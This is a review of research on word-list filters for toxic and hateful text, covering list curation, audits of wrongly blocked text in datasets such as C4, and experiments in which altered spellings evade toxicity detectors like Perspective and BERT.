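The hand-checked list did better than two lists about three times as long. Wiegand and colleagues blame ambiguous entries, such as "bag", "Tim" and "yellow" in the longer lists and "pancake" and "Pepsi" in Hatebase. Strict voting had kept most such words out of their own list.

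The last column is needed because the classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments with any of the four shorter lists scored exactly the same as a program that never flags anything. Only 11.6% of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, and each classifier's only input was the frequency of listed words in a comment, so it apparently learned to label every comment harmless. An ordinary word-list filter flags every match, so these runs make the short lists look worse than they would be in use.

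The same experiment shows how much a classifier gains from training on the site where it will be used. One trained system, which used a wide range of features but no list from this project, averaged 84 when the training and test posts came from the same collection and 58 when they came from different ones. The classifier using the longest and best list fell only from 71 to 67. Wiegand and colleagues found that trained systems learn a collection's topics along with its abuse. In the Twitter collection, for example, 95% of the posts containing "football" were abusive, because many of the sexist posts were about sport. The word is a misleading clue elsewhere, whereas abusive words keep much of their meaning from site to site.

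On this evidence, Sood and colleagues' classifier would probably have lost much of its advantage on another site. An operator who has several thousand labelled comments from their own forum has good reason to train a classifier, but one who doesn't may well do better with a carefully checked list.

Even the best list did much worse on abuse that contains no abusive words. Wiegand and colleagues examined two collections in which a large share of the abuse was of this implicit kind. When, of the abusive posts, they kept only those in which raters had marked an abusive word, the list's average score rose from 64 to 80 on the collection from various websites and from 62 to 73 on the Twitter collection.

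### Growing a list automatically

Checking by hand is slow, and Wiegand and colleagues argue that any such list will need updating. One of their examples is "remoaner", a British insult for someone who complains about the result of the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They therefore used the judgements on their 1,650 words to train a program that could judge other words.

The simpler of their two methods used word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near a given word. Words used in similar surroundings have similar vectors. The method linked each word to the words with the most similar vectors and spread the labels "abusive" and "not abusive" along the links.

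The other method combined word vectors with dictionary definitions, labels such as "derogatory", how often a word appeared in very negative reviews of people, and whether Twitter users wrote it after "called me a". Wiegand and colleagues tested the method on their hand-checked words, where the full combination had an F1 of 82, compared with 76 for word vectors alone. They then applied it to the negative words in Wiktionary, and it selected 2,989 as abusive.

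In the nine runs that leave out training on Wikipedia, the list grown by similarity scored only about one point more than the hand-checked list, though it had more than five times as many words. The list grown with more clues scored about four points more. Some of that gain may not come from the extra words, because with this list the classifier also used the program's confidence in each word, while with the hand-checked list it only counted matches.

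The longer list also contained about 800 adjectives, which most existing lists neglect. Wiegand and colleagues noticed that people who disguise an abusive noun often leave the adjective before it unchanged, as in "sneaky id1ot". A classifier can use "sneaky" as a hint even if it doesn't recognise the noun. A word-list filter that blocked every message containing "sneaky" would block too many harmless ones, so only systems that weigh words against each other can benefit from the adjectives.

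To update an older list, Ali and colleagues started with the 749 words left after cleaning six published lists and looked for other words whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 and settled on 0.75. This produced lists of 1,006, 1,010 or 1,433 words, depending on which program supplied the vectors.

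The process was only partly automatic, because people labelled every candidate by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. If the same proportion held for the longest list, someone had to read about 1,070 candidates to add 684 words. Rejections on this scale are unsurprising, because words have similar vectors when people use them in similar contexts, and harmless words can appear in the same contexts as offensive ones. Ali and colleagues had removed "India" from the starting list because the program would otherwise have proposed the names of other countries as slurs.

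They then trained and tested two kinds of classifier with each list, using about 86,000 Twitter posts. One was a linear support vector machine, like the classifier in the news-site test, and the other was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The figures are for hateful posts, a category that included abusive posts.

| List | Words | Linear: precision | Linear: recall | Forest: precision | Forest: recall |
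|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 749 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Grown with Word2Vec | 1,006 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Grown with GloVe | 1,010 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Grown with BERT | 1,433 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Precision improved in all six comparisons, but recall rose in only one, stayed the same in one and fell in four. The best result came from the random forest with the longest list, where recall rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

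Adding words to a plain word-list filter without removing any can't lower its recall, because the filter still flags everything it flagged before. The results in the table, however, depend on what each classifier learned to do with the list. The 1,433-word list raised recall by 19 percentage points in one classifier and lowered it by seven in the other, so neither figure measures what the list would achieve by itself.

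The published figures also have problems. Ali and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for the linear classifier with the 1,006-word list, but their precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.68 give 0.77. The linear classifier with the 1,433-word list and the random forest with the 1,006-word list have the same seven scores to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The table's accuracy of 0.85 in the best case also looks wrong, because the reported precision and recall imply about 0.89.

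Ali and colleagues present the update as a response to changing language. As evidence, they report that classifiers built by Davidson and colleagues in 2017 were 90% accurate on the original posts but 76% accurate on a newer collection. However, the newer posts date from 2016 and 2017, which left very little time for slang to change. Different people also labelled the two collections, and about 83% of the original posts were hateful or offensive, compared with about 37% of the newer ones. Wiegand and colleagues saw much larger falls just from testing classifiers on posts from another site. Some of the 14-point drop may be due to new words, but this comparison can't separate their effect from that of the other differences.

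### Lists combined with language models

Ali and colleagues also combined their lists with language models related to BERT. To each model's representation of a post, they attached a row of ones and zeros showing which listed words the post contained. They tested each model with no list, with the 749-word list and with the 1,433-word list on six collections.

The published scores for four of the models (RoBERTa, Detoxify, HurtBERT and BERT-HateXplain) allow 24 comparisons. Adding the 749-word list raised F1 in 19 of them, and the average gain across all 24 was nearly five percentage points. Replacing it with the 1,433-word list raised F1 in eight, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in eight, and the average changed by less than half a point.

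The researchers then ran their combined system on their unlabelled Twitter sample from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663 posts, and the automated service they used for comparison flagged 678. The two sets shared 598 posts. The 65 posts that only the combined system flagged mostly contained newer words, including "thot" and "sigma", which shows that updating a list does change what a system flags.

Some of the new matches may not be toxic, though. Ali and colleagues print two examples for these words: "typical sigma behavior", which could be mockery or praise, and "i am your local thot", in which the writer describes themselves. The test also didn't measure recall or precision, because nobody had labelled the whole collection.

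Adding words to a model's vocabulary is different from giving it a list of toxic words. In *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation*, Desai, Kewalramani and Mandal (2025) added a few dozen slang words and altered spellings to the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary, so BERT could treat each one as a single token instead of splitting it into fragments. The new entries were not marked as toxic or harmless, so the model still had to learn from labelled tweets what each one meant.

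Desai and colleagues used the same 24,783 tweets from Davidson and colleagues, and kept about 5,000 of them for testing. They trained the model on reduced sets of tweets, chosen because they contained distinctive words, with and without the additional vocabulary:

| Share of training tweets kept | Accuracy without added words | Accuracy with added words |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.13% | 96.45% |
| 70% | 96.31% | 96.37% |
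| 60% | 95.80% | 96.35% |
| 50% | 95.50% | 95.86% |

The added words helped every time, but only by three to 27 tweets out of about 5,000. Differences this small could come largely from chance, such as which tweets were in the test set. Desai and colleagues don't report a run with both the added words and all the training tweets, so the table doesn't show whether the words help a model that has plenty of examples. Standard BERT reached 96.27% when trained on all the training tweets. Most offensive tweets probably contained enough familiar words for the model to classify them without the additions.

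In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) make a word list more useful by having a language model check each match, whereas an ordinary filter would act on it at once. Their list contains 3,904 English terms that are derogatory towards a group, each with a description of its offensive and harmless meanings. When a tweet contains a listed term, the model reads the tweet and the description and decides which meaning the writer intended.

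They built the list largely by machine, starting with 11,310 English terms that Wiktionary labels as derogatory, offensive or vulgar. They then used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from February 2025, to remove general insults and terms that do not demean a particular group. Two legal experts checked a tenth of the 3,904 remaining entries and found more than 90% of them satisfactory. At that rate, a few hundred entries in the full list may need correction, though most of the faults in the sample were minor.

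The system also has a second route, in which a language model looks for hateful content without using the list. It flags a tweet if either route does. To test it, Liartis and colleagues had 18 people from organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights label 600 English, 400 French and 600 Greek tweets, with three people judging each tweet. They tried both Claude and smaller models from the Llama family. These are the recall figures:

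| Language and model | List route | Model without the list | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| French, Llama-based | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Even with 3,904 entries, the English list route found at most 36% of the hateful tweets. Its recall would probably have been higher if the researchers had not left common insults off the list. But the list found many tweets that the models missed. Adding it to Claude raised recall in English by 13 percentage points, so Claude alone had missed almost half of the hateful tweets that the list route caught. Precision barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92. With the smaller English model, recall also rose, but precision fell by five points and F1 stayed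 at 0.82.

Part of the gain comes from the instructions. Liartis and colleagues told the model in the second route to count a slur as hate speech only if the writer directed it at a person or group. The list route could flag slurs not directed at anyone, so it was bound to find some tweets that the model in the second route was told to ignore. The researchers also tried asking the model to look for derogatory terms in general, which improved its results slightly, but it still did worse than the two routes together. They suggest that the list helps most with rare and recent terms, which have little effect on average scores because few tweets contain them.

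The precision figures would be lower on an ordinary forum, because Liartis and colleagues chose their tweets so that roughly half were hateful. If exactly half were, a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.89 mean that the English system wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless tweets. On a forum where only 5% of messages were hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 38%. The real figure might be higher, since harmless tweets picked from collections about hate speech are probably harder to judge than everyday conversation. In the news-site test, by comparison, 9.4% of the comments were profane, which was the site's actual rate.

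## Audits of harmless text that word lists block

To audit a word list, researchers collect text that the list flags and have people judge how much of it is harmless. The Scunthorpe problem came from substring matching, but most of the harmless text in these audits contains a listed word in full, so whole-word matching would still block it.

### Why later entries tend to cost more

People who compile a list usually start with insults everyone recognises, and most of those have few innocent uses. The remaining words are more often ambiguous. Some are regional, such as "bloody", which is a swear word in Britain and Australia but usually describes blood in the United States. Others are slurs that the people they target have reclaimed, or ordinary words repurposed as insults.

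Suppose a forum receives 1,600 toxic messages a month, and its word list flags 1,000 messages, 800 of them toxic. The operator could add an everyday word that appears in 400 unflagged messages a month and is abusive in one use in 200. Alternatively, the operator could add 100 rare insults, each of which appears in one unflagged message a month and is abusive nine times in ten.

| | Flagged | Toxic | Precision | Recall |
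|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 50% |
| With one everyday word | 1,400 | 802 | 57% | 50% |
| With 100 rare insults | 1,100 | 890 | 81% | 56% |

The everyday word catches two more toxic messages and blocks 398 harmless ones. Adding it makes sense only if the operator considers missing a toxic message at least 199 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The 100 rare insults don't cause this problem. Precision falls when the new matches are toxic less often than the old ones, and it falls furthest when the new word is common, so the harm from one bad entry can outweigh the benefit of a hundred good ones.

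Hatebase, a database of terms that internet users have identified as hate speech, includes "India", although Ali and colleagues say that the overwhelming majority of the word's uses are harmless. They removed such words by checking their list against a set of very common words and against terms marked as uninformative in an existing test set for hate-speech detectors. Deleting "India" from a word list stops the filter from blocking everyone who mentions the country, but it also lets through the rare message that uses the word as a slur.

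### How often a match is hateful

The best-known audit of Hatebase is *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017). They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a Hatebase term, collected all 85.4 million of those users' available tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid workers classed each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The workers were instructed that an offensive word alone did not make a tweet hate speech.

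Workers judged tweets that contained words listed in Hatebase. By majority vote, they labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, 76% offensive but not hate speech, and 16.6% neither. They were unanimous in calling a tweet hate speech in 1.3% of cases. The harmless tweets included some that matched the Hatebase entries "charlie" and "bird".

The Hatebase list had a precision of about 5% for hate speech and about 81% for offensive language in general. The lower figure is partly due to a strict definition of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues cite a comparable study in which 11.6% of tweets counted as hateful, and they noticed that their workers tended to label sexist insults as offensive rather than hateful. Even so, an operator who banned people for hate speech because of a Hatebase match would nearly always be wrong.

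The same words can also indicate hate more precisely in some places than in others. Teh and Cheng (2020), in *Profanity and Hate Speech Detection*, collected tweets from Australia, Malaysia and the United States by searching for common swear words and other terms, including "god", "dog" and "chinese". Three people read each of 1,000 tweets per country and judged 45% of the Australian tweets hateful, compared with 23.9% of the Malaysian and 19.4% of the American ones. The country labels may be unreliable because the published search radius of 10,000 miles from each capital would cover much of the world.

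### Web pages removed from training data

Developers of language models also use word lists to clean their training text. For example, Google researchers built C4, a collection of English web pages, from a 2019 crawl of the web. They discarded every page that contained any word on a public list published by Shutterstock. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

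In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt C4 without its word-list filter and compared the two versions. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed. Length alone increases the risk that a harmless page will be blocked. If a listed word appeared harmlessly once in every 10,000 tokens, a 430-token page would have a 4% chance of containing one, and a 1,400-token page would have a 13% chance.

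The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% of pages may still have been harmful, because a page about politics can also be hateful, and nobody read all the pages.

The word list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations than mentions of other identities. Dodge and colleagues read small samples of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of those harmless pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most pages in both samples, however, did contain the kind of material the list was meant to remove.

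The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The model may misclassify web pages because it was trained on tweets. Reclaimed slurs could also affect the comparison, since the same word might lead the model to class a page as African American English and cause the list to remove it. The researchers recommend not using word lists at all to build training collections.

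In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared the C4 list with a shorter version of Hatebase by Davidson and colleagues. They took five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, found the named people in them, and counted how many mentions of them were in sentences each list would remove. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones.

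| People mentioned | C4 list | Pruned Hatebase list |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Western women | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Post-colonial men | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Post-colonial women | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The C4 list removed about 4% of the mentions of women, nearly twice the rate for men. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The list's most frequent match, "dick", is also a man's name, and because the sentences were chosen for naming someone, some of those matches are probably names.

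A later audit found much higher percentages, but only among sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 72,659 such sentences, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates do not measure how much of all text about either group the list removes. The comparison does suggest that the C4 list is more likely to flag text about transgender people. The pruned Hatebase list showed a slight difference in the other direction, flagging 3.5% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people.

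The researchers also gave 500 sentences to two linguistics students, who would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure combines results for the two word lists and two trained classifiers, and the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students were also judging what a language model should learn from, which is a looser standard than most forums would apply. They wanted to keep some sentences for their practical information or political opinions.

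### Reclaimed slurs and in-group use

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adopts a distinction between two forms. In pride reclamation, people present the word as an acceptable name for the group, as many now do with "queer". In insular reclamation, they use it as a sign of camaraderie but still treat it as unacceptable in general. Deleting the word from the filter's list suits pride reclamation. With insular reclamation, deleting it also lets outsiders use the word as an insult, while keeping it blocks messages between friends who use it with each other.

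The researchers therefore asked people from the affected groups whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the group and, separately, whether it should if the author did not. A word-list filter has no information about the author. Even that information would not always be enough, because members of a group can also say derogatory things to each other, as stated in the instructions in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

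Spelling sometimes helps distinguish hateful from harmless uses of a slur. Davidson and colleagues found that a racial slur was generally associated with hate speech when it ended in "-er", but that many Twitter users wrote the "-a" form in everyday conversation. A list can include the first form and omit the second. However, the forms are only two edits apart, so an edit-distance check loose enough to catch more disguises could treat them as the same word.

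Trained systems also struggle with this distinction. Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, built a small classifier to find reclaimed uses in tweets containing words associated with LGBTQ+ people. Its F1 for reclaimed uses was 0.81 in Italian, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.31 in English. The published scores imply that about 9% of the English test tweets were reclaimed uses, compared with 19% of the Italian ones, so the classifier had fewer English examples to learn from. This was one entry in a 19-team competition, and a larger model might do better.

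To test how Twitch's filter treats harmless text, Shukla and colleagues chose 20 phrases that were not slurs but often appeared in offensive posts, and had the language model GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. The filter blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear. A streamer can permit a blocked phrase, but then hostile viewers can use it too.

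This test was designed to be hard, so it does not give the error rate in an ordinary chat. When the researchers sent harmless posts from four existing collections, the filter blocked 2% to 9% of the posts from three of them and 41% from the fourth, which people had written to fool hate-speech detectors. Twitch's filter also uses machine learning, so the results don't isolate the effect of a list. But the researchers suspect that a separate, site-wide list screens messages first, because some messages reached neither the chat nor the filter's records, and most of those contained particular slurs.

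### Pruning, severity tags and human review

Defenders of word lists can reply that these audits mostly tested crude lists, applied crudely. Davidson and colleagues say that anyone who must use a list should prefer a small, precise one to a larger one with higher recall. Their pruned version of Hatebase removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group in the table above. It still needed work, because its five most frequent matches included "slave", "married to" and "of white", which are common in history and biography.

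A word list can have very high precision if it only has to find swearing. Teh and Cheng report that the list Wang and colleagues compiled for Twitter had a precision of 98.84% and a recall of 72.03% on that task, whereas the shared lists in Sood and colleagues' test had a precision of 49% to 64%. Careful selection probably explains some of the difference, but the two groups also used different definitions and sites.

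A long list can be precise too, if experts choose the words for a particular purpose. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) used 1,300 misogynistic terms that other researchers had assembled from feminist studies of language. The authors read 100 posts from The Red Pill, a Reddit community known for hostility to women, that each contained a listed term, and judged 87 misogynistic. The list was far more precise than Hatebase, a list of similar length, was for hate speech. But misogyny was common in that community, so an ambiguous word was more likely to be misogynistic there than on a general forum.

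*Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) compares an expert-made misogyny list with a general toxicity classifier. The researchers trained two language models, each on posts from a different "incel" community on Reddit, whose members blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. One community was known to be more misogynistic than the other. The list detected that difference in the text the models produced, while the classifier did not meaningfully distinguish them. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and the findings concern totals over many texts. A list can rank two sources correctly despite many wrong matches if the errors affect both about equally, but a filter has to be right about each message.

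Severity tags let an operator keep a doubtful word on a list without treating it like a slur. Hatebase gives each term an offensiveness score from 0 to 100. ToxicTrig, which the blog post *Negative words can be harmful* offers as a replacement for the C4 list, has three categories: harmless names for minorities, possibly offensive names for them (including reclaimed slurs), and other possibly offensive words. The post reports no test of whether the categories reduce wrongful blocking. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a system already used on training data. It scores web addresses by the listed words they contain and gives more weight to more severe words.

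An operator can also send matches to a moderator instead of blocking them. In the invented forum above, no harmless messages would then be blocked because of the everyday word, but a moderator would have to read 400 more messages a month to find two toxic ones. At ten seconds each, that takes a little over an hour. Fifty such words would take more than 55 hours a month, so even a list used only for review needs pruning.

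A trained classifier can do some of this reading. Teh and Cheng trained one on the tweets their search terms found. Its F1 score for hateful tweets was 0.84 for Australia, but only 0.47 for Malaysia and 0.43 for the United States, where fewer of the matches were hateful. These results suggest that the classifier worked best where the word list was already fairly precise.

### Estimating misses from flagged text

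An audit of flagged text can measure precision but not recall, because the sample contains none of the toxic messages that the list missed. Teh and Cheng tried to get around this with Bayes' theorem, which gives:

recall = (share of matching tweets that are hateful × share of all tweets that match) ÷ share of all tweets that are hateful.

For the United States, this was 0.194 × 0.0773 ÷ 0.05, or 30%. The same calculation gave 37% for Malaysia and 70% for Australia.

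Teh and Cheng took only the first number in each calculation from their own audit. The second came from Wang and colleagues, who had used a different list. The 5% came from Davidson and colleagues, whose sample contained only tweets with a Hatebase term, though Teh and Cheng note that a study of bullying on another site had found a similar rate. If 10% of all tweets were hateful, the Australian recall would be 35%. If 2% were, it would be 174%, which is impossible, so at least one of the numbers would have to be wrong.

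Measuring a list's misses directly requires people to label messages that it did not flag. This is slow when misses are rare. If 1% of unflagged messages are toxic, someone must read about 10,000 of them to find 100. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues instead had a language model label 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. It classed 2,948 of them as toxic or demeaning to a group, but the model also makes mistakes.

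## Experiments with deliberately altered words

Tests on ordinary comments don't measure how well a filter works when people try to get past it, so researchers have changed the spelling of some words in toxic comments and run a detector on them again. They call such changes adversarial noise because the purpose is to make the detector miss the text.

An exact-match word list misses every spelling it doesn't contain, so researchers have mostly tested trained models, which can also use the rest of the message. Some of their results suggest roughly how much adding spellings could improve a list.

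### Early tests on trained detectors

Perspective, a service from Google and its offshoot Jigsaw, scores how toxic a text is, from 0% to 100%. Soon after its launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine phrases from its website that scored between 79% and 91%. When they misspelled the insults or put full stops or spaces inside them, the scores dropped to between 2% and 20%. For example, swapping two letters of "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

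The researchers assumed a writer who keeps trying changes until the score drops, so these nine results don't give a failure rate. Perspective performed somewhat better when they altered toxic words at random. But a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so a writer could reuse it.

Hosseini and colleagues considered three remedies. They thought it impractical to train a model on every variant of every word, and they expected a spell checker to raise more false alarms. They also suggested temporarily blocking users whose messages the filter repeatedly flags, which would slow their search for a spelling that gets through.

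Three years later, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) included a larger set of spelling tests in *HateCheck*. They wrote 3,728 short sentences to test for particular weaknesses in hate-speech detectors, and five people checked each sentence's label. They altered the spelling in 760 of the hateful sentences. They ran all the sentences through Perspective and two copies of BERT, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. The table gives the share of hateful sentences that each system flagged.

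| Hateful sentences with | Sentences | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 133 | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| Letters missing | 140 | 59% | 48% | 74% |
| Spaces between words missing | 141 | 68% | 51% | 80% |
| Spaces added inside a word | 173 | 44% | 38% | 74% |
| Digits in place of letters | 173 | 48% | 44% | 68% |
| Normal spelling | 1,803 | 83% | 73% | 95% |

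Perspective missed about 5% of the hateful sentences with normal spelling and about 24% of those with altered spelling. The two BERT models missed roughly half of the altered ones. The normal and altered sets contain different sentences, so the gaps are not due to spelling alone. A fourth system, SiftNinja, flagged only 9% of all the hateful sentences, so its spelling results mean little.

Perspective did far better here than in the 2017 test, but the two tests aren't comparable. Röttger and colleagues used a different Perspective score, the one for identity attacks, and did not search for changes to words that would defeat it. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not improved significantly since 2017, though the paper's experiments tested negation rather than spelling.

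### A simulated attacker with 50,000 words

Hosseini and colleagues could see Perspective's score after every attempt. Kurita and colleagues pointed out that ordinary users usually see only whether a post gets through. But anyone can download comments that other people have labelled as toxic, so in 2019 Kurita's team simulated an attacker who uses such data to work out which words to disguise, without consulting the detector.

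The attacker's list came from a logistic regression, a simple bag-of-words model, trained on 1.78 million labelled comments. It contained the 50,000 tokens with the highest weights for toxicity. "Idiot" ranked first, followed by "idiots" and "stupidity", and the top 100 also included "rubbish", "clown" and "silly".

A program then altered the test comments. For each listed token, it picked one of three changes at random: shuffling the letters between the first and last, replacing some letters with look-alike characters, or substituting the most similar word from a dictionary. It also repeated harmless phrases from the comment to dilute any remaining toxic words.

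The researchers tested four detectors on about 64,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, taken from the Jigsaw 2018 collection, and on only 860 tweets from OffensEval 2019. The figures below show recall before and after the program altered the test comments.

| Detector | Jigsaw, original | Jigsaw, altered | OffensEval, original | OffensEval, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.621 | 0.246 |
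| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.633 | 0.350 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.596 | 0.350 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.597 | 0.721 | 0.342 |

Logistic regression lost 58% of its recall on Jigsaw, and BERT lost about 35%. A second table in the same paper gives BERT's recall on the altered text as 0.604. On OffensEval, BERT lost more than half its recall, which left it level with fastText and ELMo. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites a larger drop from a 2024 experiment, in which look-alike and invisible characters cut the accuracy of a detector built on ALBERT, a relative of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%.

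Kurita and colleagues also tested the two parts of the attack separately on BERT. Altered spellings alone cut its recall on Jigsaw from 0.914 to 0.608, while filler alone cut it only to 0.882. Filler would not affect a word-list filter, because adding harmless words doesn't remove a match.

An attack achieves little if it also makes the comment harmless or unreadable. To check this, the researchers took 200 Jigsaw comments, half of them toxic, and had ten people rate the original and altered versions. Each version received two ratings, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. Raters gave the original a higher toxicity rating in 14% of cases, and the difference between versions was not statistically significant at the 1% level.

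So the changes probably didn't remove the toxicity from most comments, but they may have weakened it in some. Half of the comments were harmless to begin with, so their toxicity could hardly drop. If all the drops were in the toxic half, readers found the original more toxic than the altered version for 28% of the comments in that half.

### The attacker's list and the defender's list

The simulated attacker, a program, used the 50,000-word list to choose which words to disguise. None of the detectors used the list to find toxic comments. Kurita and colleagues remark that manually curating more toxic words would probably strengthen the attack, because the program would disguise more of the words that show a comment is toxic. They were not advising people who maintain word-list filters.

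A word list that works for an attacker can be useless for filtering. In the published examples, the program altered "just", "this" and "enough" in harmless comments, so all three words must have been on the list. An attacker can misspell "just" and readers will still understand the comment, but a filter that blocked every message containing "just" would block much of the site.

An attacker who overlooks an insult leaves it undisguised, and a filter whose list lacks that insult lets it through. Kurita and colleagues name one obvious profanity missing from their own list, a compound beginning with "mother".

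However, their list may have lacked only the spelling with an asterisk in place of a vowel. They print the missing word that way, and the list contains other words in that form, such as "sh\*t". In one of their examples, the program seems to have changed a letter in the ordinary spelling of the same word, which it would have done only if that spelling was on the list. Even so, a list drawn from 1.78 million comments still missed a common spelling of a common swear word.

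Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, tested whether a curated word list makes an attack stronger. They asked three people to read 100 hateful tweets and mark the words they would disguise to get the tweets past a detector. The researchers built a small list from these choices and compared it with a much larger one, which merged Hatebase with several published lists, and with a list of the words that mattered most to a trained model.

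The program altered at most one word per tweet, except in a run where it altered every word longer than three letters. The table shows the relative drop in F1 for hateful tweets, averaged over 12 kinds of alteration and a range of detectors.

| How the program chose the word | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|
| Any word at random | 3% |
| A random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| A match in the merged published lists | 11% |
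| A match in the list from the three readers | 13% |
| A match in the list from a trained model | 13% |
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |

The small curated list did slightly more damage than the large merged one, as Kurita and colleagues would have predicted. But the difference was only two percentage points on one collection, and the readers had an advantage because their 100 tweets came from that collection. They also matched the list from the trained model without knowing how a detector works.

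On a second Twitter collection, disguising a word from the published lists lowered F1 by only 1%, while disguising one from the model's list lowered it by 13%. Aggarwal and Zesch explain that these tweets contained relatively few swear words, so the program often found nothing to disguise. A filter using the same published lists would often have found nothing to block either.

### Why some recall survived the attack

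Logistic regression has no weight for a spelling absent from its training data, yet it still flagged 34% of the toxic Jigsaw comments after the attack. Kurita and colleagues conclude that the attack missed some of the words the model relied on, and they point to gaps in the attacker's list.

Their printed examples suggest another reason, which is that the program sometimes left listed words intact. "Pathetic", "dumbass" and "wtf" are 25th, 29th and 88th on the list, and each appears unchanged in a comment that the program had supposedly altered. This can happen because shuffling only moves the letters between the first and last. It can't change a three-letter word, and a four-letter word has only two letters to shuffle, which stay in their original order half the time. When the program chose look-alikes, it replaced each letter with a probability of 20%, so it sometimes replaced none.

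These rules determine the chance that a listed word stays intact. The last column is a minimum because it assumes that the third change, dictionary substitution, always succeeds.

| Letters in the word | Unchanged by shuffling | Unchanged by look-alikes | Unchanged overall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 41% | 30% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% | 16% |
| 8 | 3% | 17% | 7% |

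Several of the most common English swear words have three or four letters, so the program left many of them unchanged. A plain word list would have caught those too. Kurita and colleagues don't report how much of the surviving recall came from these unchanged words, from unlisted words or from the rest of the comment, but gaps in the list can't fully explain it. A person disguising a word by hand would not accidentally leave it unchanged.

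Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) noticed the same effect when they tested Perspective in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. They suggest that Perspective still recognised some variants of a comment containing "ass" because a light random alteration often left such a short word intact or changed only its capitalisation.

### Training on altered spellings

The experiment by Kurita and colleagues is also an indirect test of a longer list. They altered the training comments in the same way as the test comments and retrained the detectors. For logistic regression, this is rather like adding altered spellings to a word list, because each altered spelling that appears in training can get its own weight.

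On Jigsaw, the training raised logistic regression's recall on altered comments from 0.344 to 0.632. The attack had lowered recall by 0.478, so the training recovered about 60% of the loss. On OffensEval, recall rose from 0.246 to 0.408, recovering 43% of the loss. Even after this training, logistic regression had lower recall on altered comments than fastText, ELMo or BERT in both collections.

The conditions favoured the defender. The same program altered both the training and the test comments, using the same list and table of look-alikes. The table has only one substitute for each letter, which gives "idiot" 31 look-alike spellings. Shuffling the word's three middle letters gives five more, and dictionary substitution gives one. An operator who knew the rules could cover every disguise of "idiot" with at most 37 entries. The word would have hundreds of thousands of disguises if each letter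 had a few look-alikes and writers could also add full stops and repeat letters.

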